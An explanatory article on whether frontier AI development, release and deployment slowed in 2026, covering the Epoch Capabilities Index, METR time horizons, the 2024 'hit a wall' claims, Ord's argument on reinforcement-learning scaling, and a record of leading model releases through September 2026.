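# Whether AI development and deployment are slowing down

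## What a slowdown in AI would look like

The pace of artificial intelligence (AI) is the speed at which AI systems become more capable, reach customers or spread into everyday use. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the *frontier models*, whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. Governments and safety researchers follow the pace because it determines how long they have to prepare for the next model.

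In the second half of 2026, the news about that pace was mixed. By August, OpenAI had paused some development work, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had held models back. Siegler's column *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) therefore described the frontier as more or less paused. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. But on 5 November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded from Anthropic's internal data that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported this finding alongside Amodei's appeal. Two weeks later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported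 fast progress in public models too.

Both kinds of news can be true at once, because "AI is slowing down" can mean several different things.

### Development, release and deployment

*Development* is the training and improvement of models inside a company, whether or not the public sees them. It starts with *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. In the *reinforcement learning* (RL) that follows, developers reward the model for succeeding at tasks. *Release* means making a model available outside the company, to everyone or to selected customers. *Deployment* means putting models to use, much of it inside the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* valued the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents (programs in which a model works through a task by itself) at $2,400 in October 2026, at list prices. That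 was 62% more than in September, and two months after the August pause. The figure measures how much the agents ran, not how much good work they produced.

An invented company shows how far these can drift apart. It finishes better models all year but releases nothing new after April.

| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the best model inside the company | 100 | 104 | 109 | 115 |
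| Score of the best released model | 98 | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| Tasks that customers give its models each day (millions) | 10 | 14 | 20 | 29 |

Development speeds up here, with gains of 4, 5 and then 6 points a quarter, but releases have stopped. Deployment still grows by at least 40% a quarter because customers keep finding uses for the model they already have. Someone who watched only release dates would see a standstill and miss the growth in development and deployment.

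### Level, rate and acceleration

The *level* of a measure is its value at a given time, the *rate* is how much it changes per unit of time, and *acceleration* is the change in the rate. "Pace" below always means the rate of a stated measure. If an index rises from 150 to 165, 175 and then 180 in successive years, its pace falls from 15 points a year to 10 and then to 5. This is a slowdown, even though the index reaches a new high every year.

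When a quantity grows exponentially, whether its growth has slowed can depend on the scale used. Forecasters usually count doublings, so they would see no slowdown as long as the doubling time stays constant. If a quantity doubles every four months, it can rise from 2 hours to 16 in a year. If the doubling time then lengthens to seven months, progress has slowed a lot in terms of doublings. But the quantity will gain 16 hours in the next seven months, after gaining 14 in the previous twelve, so its average gain per month has nearly doubled. A claim of slowdown is therefore hard to assess when the scale isn't given.

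The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. A bend in a chart may therefore come from the measure rather than from a change in how fast capability is growing. This is a good reason to distrust small changes of slope in any single chart, but a much weaker reason to distrust a large change that appears in several measures built in different ways. Even those measures can share a distortion if they draw on similar tasks.

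### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Developers compare models on *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions or tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models approach full marks and the test can no longer separate them. To address this, Epoch AI computes a single score for each model from 41 benchmarks, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

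The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an unknown capability *C*, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The expected score of the model on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

an S-shaped curve that passes through half marks where capability equals difficulty. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses together, so that they reproduce the known scores as closely as possible. A model rates highly if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as hard if capable models do badly on it, as Epoch AI explained when it launched the index. Two models need not have taken the same test. If an old model and a middling one share one benchmark, and the middling one shares another with a new model, the chain of overlaps places all of them on one scale.

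The resulting number has no natural unit, so the scale is set by fixing the scores of two models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is set at 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared.

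The index is built from benchmarks, which tend to use questions whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. Because the index is a single number, a model that improves greatly in mathematics and nowhere else can score the same as one that improves a little everywhere. The score does not account for price or speed.

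### How the time horizon works

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. A horizon of twelve hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person twelve hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

To build the measure METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and has people do them to find out how long each takes. Models then attempt the same tasks. For each model METR fits a curve of the chance of success against the human time *t*,

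1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* says how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes, comes from the same curve and is always much shorter. If *b* is 1, for instance, a model with a 50% horizon of twelve hours has an 80% horizon of only three.

The human completion times are a weakness in METR's time horizons. METR averages the times of successful human attempts at each task and uses an estimate where no human succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reran the calculation with that uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the variation between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less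 than 10% in every variant. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. The growth rate could still be distorted if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

The other weak spot is at the top of the range, where a slowdown in frontier models would have to appear. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the suite had few very long tasks and the model was close to exhausting it. It spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at one doubling every four months, so a single estimate of this kind could not reveal a slowdown of a few months. METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and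 more open-ended ones.

Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests a machine can mark favor clear-cut problems, whereas work inside companies is messy and models manage far shorter stretches of it. METR's newest results partly support his argument. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Employers can therefore learn only so much from time horizons about what AI can do now. The criticism has less bearing on the pace of progress, since models could be weak at messy work and still be improving at it quickly.

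### What could cause a slowdown

*Voluntary restraint* means that a company chooses to go slower than it could. A *technical limit* means that further effort yields less improvement, or that a model does not work as intended. A *supply limit* means that chips, memory, power or data centres are scarce. Governments can also impose delays, for example by insisting on inspecting models before release. Demand can be weak too. If customers are content with a cheaper, older model, a better one earns less money to fund its successor.

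In August 2026, observers disagreed about which kind of slowdown they were seeing. Siegler listed several possible reasons, including fear of losing control of the models, a wish to rein in spending before going public, a shortage of computing capacity, and the White House's plan to vet frontier models. He also included the cynics' view that the leading companies wanted to shut rivals out. He noted that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon now seemed comfortable letting others lead at the frontier, which looks more like doubt about the value of having the best model than like caution.

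Different causes affect different stages of AI work. A technical limit shows first in development. Government vetting delays release, but a company can keep training while it waits. Weak demand appears first in deployment and slows development only later, when budgets shrink. A chip shortage limits both training and serving customers, since both use the same machines, and the company has to choose between them. Restraint can affect any stage, which is one reason outsiders find it hard to confirm.

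### How long a slowdown takes to show

Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and slows to 10. It still rises, but it falls 5 points further below the old trend each year. If a single score is uncertain by about 2 points either way, the shortfall can't be distinguished from that uncertainty until it reaches 2 points, which takes 2/5 of a year, or about five months. In general, the time it takes to detect a slowdown is the uncertainty divided by the drop in the yearly pace.

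| Pace after the change (points a year, from 15) | Months until the shortfall exceeds 2 points | Months until it exceeds 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 13 | 12 | 18 |

An outright halt would show within weeks, but a mild slowdown could go unnoticed for a year or more. The two-point figure is also slightly optimistic, because Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the ECI extended as far as 2.1 points either side of the score for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) and 3.2 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

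This calculation assumes that the analyst knows the old trend exactly and that a new leading model arrives just when the shortfall becomes visible, but in practice the frontier moves in jumps and stays flat in between. Averaging scores from several models would reduce independent errors, but not errors that come from shared benchmarks. Accelerations also take time to establish. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration of the ECI to April 2024, in an analysis with data running to at least November 2025. By the same calculation, a drop from 15 points to 10 that began with OpenAI's pause in August 2026 would not stand out before January 2027, even if every new model went on sale the day it was finished.

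### Models that exist before the public sees them

A finished model may spend weeks or months in testing and internal use before its release, and some models never come out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models from METR's November report, with training runs that ended in July, in August to September and in September to October 2026. All three were better than anything the public had seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* RSI stands for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better successors, which in turn build better ones, with little or no human involvement. People who study the pace of AI development care so much about unreleased models because of this possibility, since a company can use a model to speed up its research long before selling it.

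If the gap between completion and release stays constant, public data are late but show the correct pace. With a three-month gap, the public chart for December describes the laboratory in September. A changing gap is more misleading because it alters the apparent pace. If development rises by a steady 15 points a year while the gap widens from two months to six, the public receives only eight months' worth of progress that year, and the public index rises by 10 points. This matches the slowdown in the worked example, even though development has not slowed. If the company then clears its backlog and the gap returns to two months over the following year, the public index will rise by 20 points and look like a surge.

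Estimates of Anthropic's rate of progress may depend on which models are included and which version of the capability index is used. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single step up at the Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times the earlier pace to about 1.9 times. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on the public ECI, while Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, probably with a larger set of internal tests.

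METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that outsiders had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of the year. But companies can restrict what outsiders publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better), asked other companies to do the same, and proposed the figure as a way to measure pacing. This figure is available as soon as pretraining ends, months before any customer could test the model, but only the company can produce it.

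## The 2024–2025 claim that AI had hit a wall

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that AI progress was slowing because bigger models no longer brought the gains their developers had hoped for. The forecast of a general slowdown turned out to be wrong, or at least early, so the episode is a useful check on similar claims amid the mixed news of late 2026.

### The reports

The best-known report, The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*, was about large language models, the text-predicting models behind products such as ChatGPT, and in particular OpenAI's next one, code-named Orion. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), employees who tested Orion found it better than OpenAI's existing models, but it improved on them by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.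 It might not be reliably better at coding. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* added that Orion had matched GPT-4 only a quarter of the way through its training, which makes the small final gain more striking. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* concluded that language models seemed to have hit a ceiling.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and its scores support the anonymous employees' account. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored about 21 points above InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, while GPT-4.5 scored 11 points above GPT-4. The InstructGPT score is rough, but the earlier gain is still larger if we use the top of that score's 90% range.

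Reuters carried similar remarks from leading scientists, which Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* interpreted as a possible threat to an "AI bubble". One of them, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. At the NeurIPS research conference that December, he said that pretraining as we know it would end, because there is only one internet to learn from. He listed several things that might come next, including having models use more computation when answering, and did not predict an end to progress.

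Two disappointments followed in 2025. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, because staff doubted that it improved enough on earlier versions. This is weak evidence of an industry-wide limit, since Meta was already behind. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta did release, scored 133 on the ECI, while OpenAI's o3, released the same month, scored 147. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, many users found it little better than the models it replaced. Some asked for GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it within days.

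### The argument for a slowdown

Behind these reports was an argument about *compute*, the total amount of calculation that goes into a model. During pretraining, a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as compute grows. Researchers call this regularity a *scaling law*:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05).

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford uses this exponent in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). The exponent implies that ten times the compute removes about 11% of the error and a hundred times removes about 21%. Halving the error takes 2^20 (about a million) times the compute, and halving it again takes a million times more again. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord called this a pretty bad scaling relationship, even though it has held over many orders of magnitude.

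Scaling laws predict diminishing returns even when they hold exactly, so diminishing returns alone don't support the claim, made in some 2024 headlines, that the laws were breaking down. Ord takes no position on whether the laws will continue to hold. He argues that adding processors is becoming a less practical way to make pretrained models more useful, because each further step costs so much more than the last.

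The claim also rested on the limited supply of training text. Pretraining compute is roughly six times the number of *parameters* (the adjustable numbers in a model) multiplied by the number of *tokens* (word fragments) it is trained on. If a developer increases both in proportion, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a run with a hundred times the compute would need 148 trillion. But The Information's sources, as quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, said that developers had "largely squeezed as much out of that type of data as they can". OpenAI had set up a team to find ways to keep improving its models as new training data ran short.

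So each step forward would need far more compute and text, and good text was running out. Progress would therefore slow if larger pretraining runs remained its main source. That assumption, which usually went unstated, was the one that turned out to be wrong.

### What the argument missed

OpenAI had released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, two months before the Orion story. To train such a model, a developer gives it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out a long chain of steps, and if the final answer is right, training makes that kind of reasoning more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning, gets around the shortage of text because the model produces its own reasoning, and the developer needs only problems and a way to check the answers.

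Reasoning models also made it worthwhile to spend more compute on *inference*, which means running a finished model to produce answers. Earlier models gained little from thinking for longer. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* gives an example of a reasoning model that could make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long, and these longer chains improved it more than the training did by itself. People at OpenAI disputed the Orion story on these grounds almost immediately. One post, from 10 November 2024, pointed out that scaling now had two dimensions, training time and inference time.

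Scores from Epoch AI show how much this mattered.

| Model | Released | Reasoning model | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | no | 126.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | yes | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | no | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | yes | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | yes | 150.0 |

GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 after two years. That is close to the 6 points a year that non-reasoning models had been gaining, so pretraining had not stopped working. But o1 had scored 5 points higher than GPT-4.5 two months earlier. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which scored about 129. If so, RL and longer answers added more than 13 points to an existing model, which is more than GPT-4.5 gained over GPT-4.

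The table also helps to explain the reaction to GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4 but only 3 above o3, which paying customers had been using since April, so they had already seen most of the improvement in smaller steps. At release, GPT-5's score was almost exactly on the trend line for reasoning models, while the older trend would have reached only about 138 by then.

The disappointment over GPT-5 is weak evidence about what bigger pretraining runs would achieve, because GPT-5 appears to have used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI, which made that estimate in September 2025, puts GPT-5 at about 6 × 10^25 calculations, with a range from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The range is wide because OpenAI does not publish the number. If the estimate is right, OpenAI got a much better model than GPT-4.5 from a smaller training run.

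Even before reasoning models, progress came from more than increasing model size. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* notes that by late 2024, models such as Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B outperformed the original GPT-4 overall, despite having fewer parameters than GPT-3.

### Progress had sped up

The best scores were probably already rising faster than before when reports appeared that AI had hit a wall. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on its index between December 2021 and December 2025, testing 5,000 possible dates for the change in slope. In the best fit, scores rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the later pace is 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one.

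Oddly, the 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before the first reasoning model came out. This is probably because the method doesn't allow a sudden jump. It fits two lines that have to meet, so if scores jump in September 2024, the steeper line has to start earlier to match them. In its April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI tried eight kinds of curve, including one with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. On three of its four measures, the separate lines did best, with a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep.

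Those three measures lean towards mathematics and programming. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a kind of task that developers had not targeted in their RL training. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. The speed-up is therefore well established for the work that companies trained their models to do, but much less so for other work.

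### Ord's case that the new methods will also run out

Sceptics have a better argument than the failed claim that AI had hit a wall. They accept that RL and longer answers kept progress going, but question how long these methods can continue to do so.

Ord started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take 10,000 times more RL compute. The training curve for o3 was roughly consistent with this, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. As a rule of thumb, ten times more RL compute gives about the same gain as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

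That was still a good use of compute while RL was a tiny part of the training budget. The table applies Ord's reasoning to a model whose pretraining uses 1 unit of compute. By his rule, the model improves by about the same amount from each row to the next.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
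| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the first two rows to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 had reached the third row. Beyond that point, almost every tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost tenfold. Ord concluded in October 2025 that perhaps one more cheap step remained. After that, further gains would have to come mainly from longer answers, which a company pays for every time someone uses its model.

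Dario Amodei described the same pattern more optimistically in early 2026, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that pretraining was still giving gains and that RL scaled the same way, with scores rising with the logarithm of training time. Amodei has an obvious interest in investors believing this, but Ord also describes a logarithmic rise, in which each equal gain takes ten times as much training as the one before. Amodei and Ord differ over how many more of these steps companies can afford. Patel pointed out that no scaling law for RL is publicly known.

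### The replies to Ord

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI answered Ord on both costs. It argued that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to get about 27% of the problems right on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its price per token was higher, so the cost fell less than the token count, to about a third in eight months. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues also found steep price declines across knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software benchmarks.

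These savings matter even at the frontier. If costs fall tenfold in a year, a company can use ten times as much computation on each answer for the same price. On Ord's figures, this would raise a middling AIME score by about 30 percentage points. That estimate is generous because part of the savings comes from small models trained to imitate larger ones, which Epoch concedes tend to be more brittle and less capable than their benchmark scores suggest. Falling costs reduce Ord's problem, but they do not remove it unless they fall as fast as the computation needed for each new advance grows.

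Epoch objected that Ord had too little data on RL. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord was estimating slopes from a handful of points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study of RL scaling, a newer method improved more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1. The 10,000-fold figure applies to the methods of 2024 and early 2025, and OpenAI had little reason to make those efficient while RL was cheap.

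Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raised a different objection, that a model may use more computation because it is doing a larger task. If it completes a two-hour task for twice the price of a one-hour task, its cost relative to a human worker hasn't changed, and that kind of growth can continue. Ord's worry applies only when the cost rises relative to what a person would charge. Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 came from doing larger tasks at a similar relative cost, but it illustrated this with invented data. Ord admitted that he had found only weak evidence of a noisy trend in the costs of METR's tasks.

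### Where the forecast stands

In February 2026, Ord predicted "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much", and appreciable slowing from 2027. He thought companies could still increase RL about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Overall, he expected scaling's contribution to AI progress to halve. The LessWrong essay *METR Time Horizons* likewise predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of compute spending.

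The data so far don't support the milder prediction for 2026, since the ECI kept rising in a straight line through June, but a small slowdown could easily go undetected in those data. Ord said in advance that METR's time horizons might keep growing because companies were spending more on each task, so the fast progress METR reported in November isn't strong evidence against him. His main forecast cannot be tested until 2027.

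Ord's argument depends on three conditions that outsiders have not been able to check. First, RL must have grown to rival pretraining at the leading companies, which keep their figures private. Second, newer RL methods must still give returns nearly as poor as those of o1 and o3. Third, no new way of turning compute into ability must arrive in time, and the 2024 argument was wrong on this point. Ord acknowledges that a new method could arrive, and draws a comparison to Moore's law (the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), in which new methods kept replacing exhausted ones.

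If the ECI started rising half as fast in January 2027, the slowdown could be visible by late spring, provided that companies were still releasing their best models as promptly as before.

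## How often new leading models came out, 2023–2026

New AI models came out more than once a week in 2026, but most did not surpass the best existing model. Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 gives Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores for 230 models released since the start of 2023. From GPT-4 onwards, only 18 of them scored higher than every earlier model.

| Release date | Model | Company | ECI score | Gain on the previous record | Days as leader |
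|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 | | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | 0.3 | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 | 1.1 | 34 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 1.2 | 38 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | 1.2 | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 6.6 | 96 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 6.0 | 104 |
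| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 2.4 | 55 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 0.5 | 58 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 2.5 | 61 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 0.3 | 42 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 | 2.8 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 2.0 | 56 |
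| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 1.2 | 28 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 2.3 | 49 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 3.2 | 47 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 0.8 | 84 by 1 September |

(The gains come from unrounded scores.)

GPT-4 led for almost a year, during which companies released more than 50 other models, before Claude 3 Opus beat it by a third of a point. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130, so the real gain between the two models may have been several points. The best public score rose by 16 points in the ten months after February 2024, though until then it could have suggested that the frontier had stopped moving.

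### Counting records and counting points

| Year | Models scored | Dates on which the record fell | Days since the previous record | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 1 | | |
| 2024 | 62 | 6 | 34 to 352 | 16.5 |
| 2025 | 60 | 7 | 16 to 104 | 12.4 |
| 2026, to 1 September | 58 | 4 | 28 to 56 | 7.4 |

There were seven records in 2025 and six in 2024, but the 2025 records were worth considerably fewer points in total. Both comparisons depend on when OpenAI released o1, which came out two weeks before the end of 2024. If OpenAI had released it in January 2025 instead, 2024 would have had five records worth 10.5 points, and 2025 would have had eight worth 18.4.

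The model count and the frontier score also imply different changes in pace for 2026. Epoch AI scored models at a rate 45% higher than in 2025, while the frontier's rate of improvement rose from 12.6 points a year between o1 and GPT-5.2 Pro to 15 points a year between GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Fable 5. This apparent modest acceleration is uncertain because the second period lasted only six months, so a two-point error in either score would change its rate by about four points a year. The 45% figure is also doubtful, because Epoch AI chooses which models to score, and many of them are small models not built to compete at the frontier.

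The rate of 14 points a year comes from a straight line fitted through the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, so it is less sensitive to any single release date. Epoch AI's other estimate, of about 15, is probably higher because it includes the jump to the first reasoning models. All four records of 2026 fell within 1.6 points of the 14-point-a-year line, two of them within about half a point. Up to June 2026, the public frontier had not slowed or sped up by an amount that the ECI could detect.

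### How long a leader lasts

People often take the quick replacement of leading models as a sign that the field is moving fast. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models after GPT-4, from February 2024 to June 2026, and found that they led for a median of about seven weeks. The September table gives the same count and median.

The two lists differ on Claude Fable 5, though. When Epoch AI counted the leaders, it had Fable 5 at 161.0, just behind GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3. ProPakistani reported an Epoch AI ranking with Fable 5 one point ahead, and in September Fable 5 led by 0.8. Epoch AI notes that new results for other models can shift scores slightly, so the order could have changed without either model being retested. The 90% intervals for the two models overlap almost completely, so it would be fairer to call June 2026 a tie.

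Some of the turnover also took place within one company. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times, but in the September table it passed from one company to another only nine times. The other eight times, OpenAI overtook its own model. It held the lead for 216 days in 2025 with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in turn, and then for another 180 days with the four models from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. The seven-week median therefore depends partly on how many releases OpenAI splits its progress into. If it had released only every second model, the median would have been longer with no change in the technology.

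Epoch AI acknowledges that it counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. A stricter count might require each new leader to beat the last counted one by at least two points, roughly the uncertainty in a score. That leaves nine:

- GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1 in 2024;
- o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro in 2025;
- GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro in 2026.

Models that cleared the threshold arrived about three months apart on average. The threshold is arbitrary, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed it by 0.04 points and GPT-5.2 Pro cleared it by 0.01. Still, three months is a better estimate than seven weeks of how often the public received a clearly better model.

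### What inflates a count of releases

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has improved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5.0 points higher than Opus 4.5, which had come out ten weeks earlier. Opus 5 scored 3.9 points higher than Opus 4.8, a smaller gain despite the bigger change in version number.

Companies also sell each generation in several sizes. OpenAI released four versions of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and only the largest, GPT-5.4 Pro, set a record. The size of a lead can also depend on which versions are compared. When Fable 5 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, put it nearly 5 points ahead of any other developer's best model on its Intelligence Index. On the ECI, the lead was 0.8 points. The two indices use different scales, but Artificial Analysis also compared Fable 5 with the standard GPT-5.5, while Epoch AI compared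 it with the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro. Fable 5's lead over the standard GPT-5.5 on the ECI was 3.8 points.

A smaller model can still be useful progress if it lowers prices, which neither the number of records nor the points gained measures. According to *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners*, GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three sizes, cost half as much as GPT-5.5. Its ECI score was practically the same, 158.9 against 158.7 for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI had halved the price of that level of ability in eleven weeks.

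Previews and limited launches make it hard to say when a model came out. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview to approved partners, and Epoch AI dates its release to 9 July, so a count of announcements could include it twice. However, some models deserve a separate entry from their previews. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 three months later, and the full version was 6.9 points better.

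Restricted access can also hide progress. Epoch AI's data include an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company at first kept from the general public, but no ECI score for it, so the public list does not show whether it set a record. In June, Anthropic gave one underlying model two names, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is for public use and has extra safeguards, which can pass a risky request to the weaker Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of the tasks that Artificial Analysis ran, mostly on scientific questions. Fable 5's published score therefore reflects both models and may understate what the stronger one can do.

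### The summer of 2026

The best public score did not rise between 9 June and 1 September, even though many new models came out. Epoch AI's table lists 20 models from ten companies released after Fable 5, and none beat it. Claude Opus 5 came closest, at 161.6, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, at 161.1.

Those twelve weeks do not show a slowdown. By 1 September the public record was 2.7 points below the trend line, which had reached 165.2, but the record always loses ground between new leaders because it stays flat while the line rises. Four earlier models had led for at least as long as Fable 5 had by then, and the record's steepest rise, when o1-mini and o1 arrived, came in the middle of those long waits.

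Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Epoch AI gave Astra a score of 167, which was 4.5 points above the best score in its table and 1.7 points above the trend line for that date. The top score had risen at a rate of about 16 points a year since GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025.

A second index supports the size of the step. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put Astra 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable 5.1, but OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for it as for Sol. Astra was also faster at some work, an improvement the ECI doesn't capture. In OpenAI's own simulations of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, while Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

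None of this shows whether the August pauses at OpenAI slowed anything down, because companies had done most of the work on September's models before then.

### Google's run of releases

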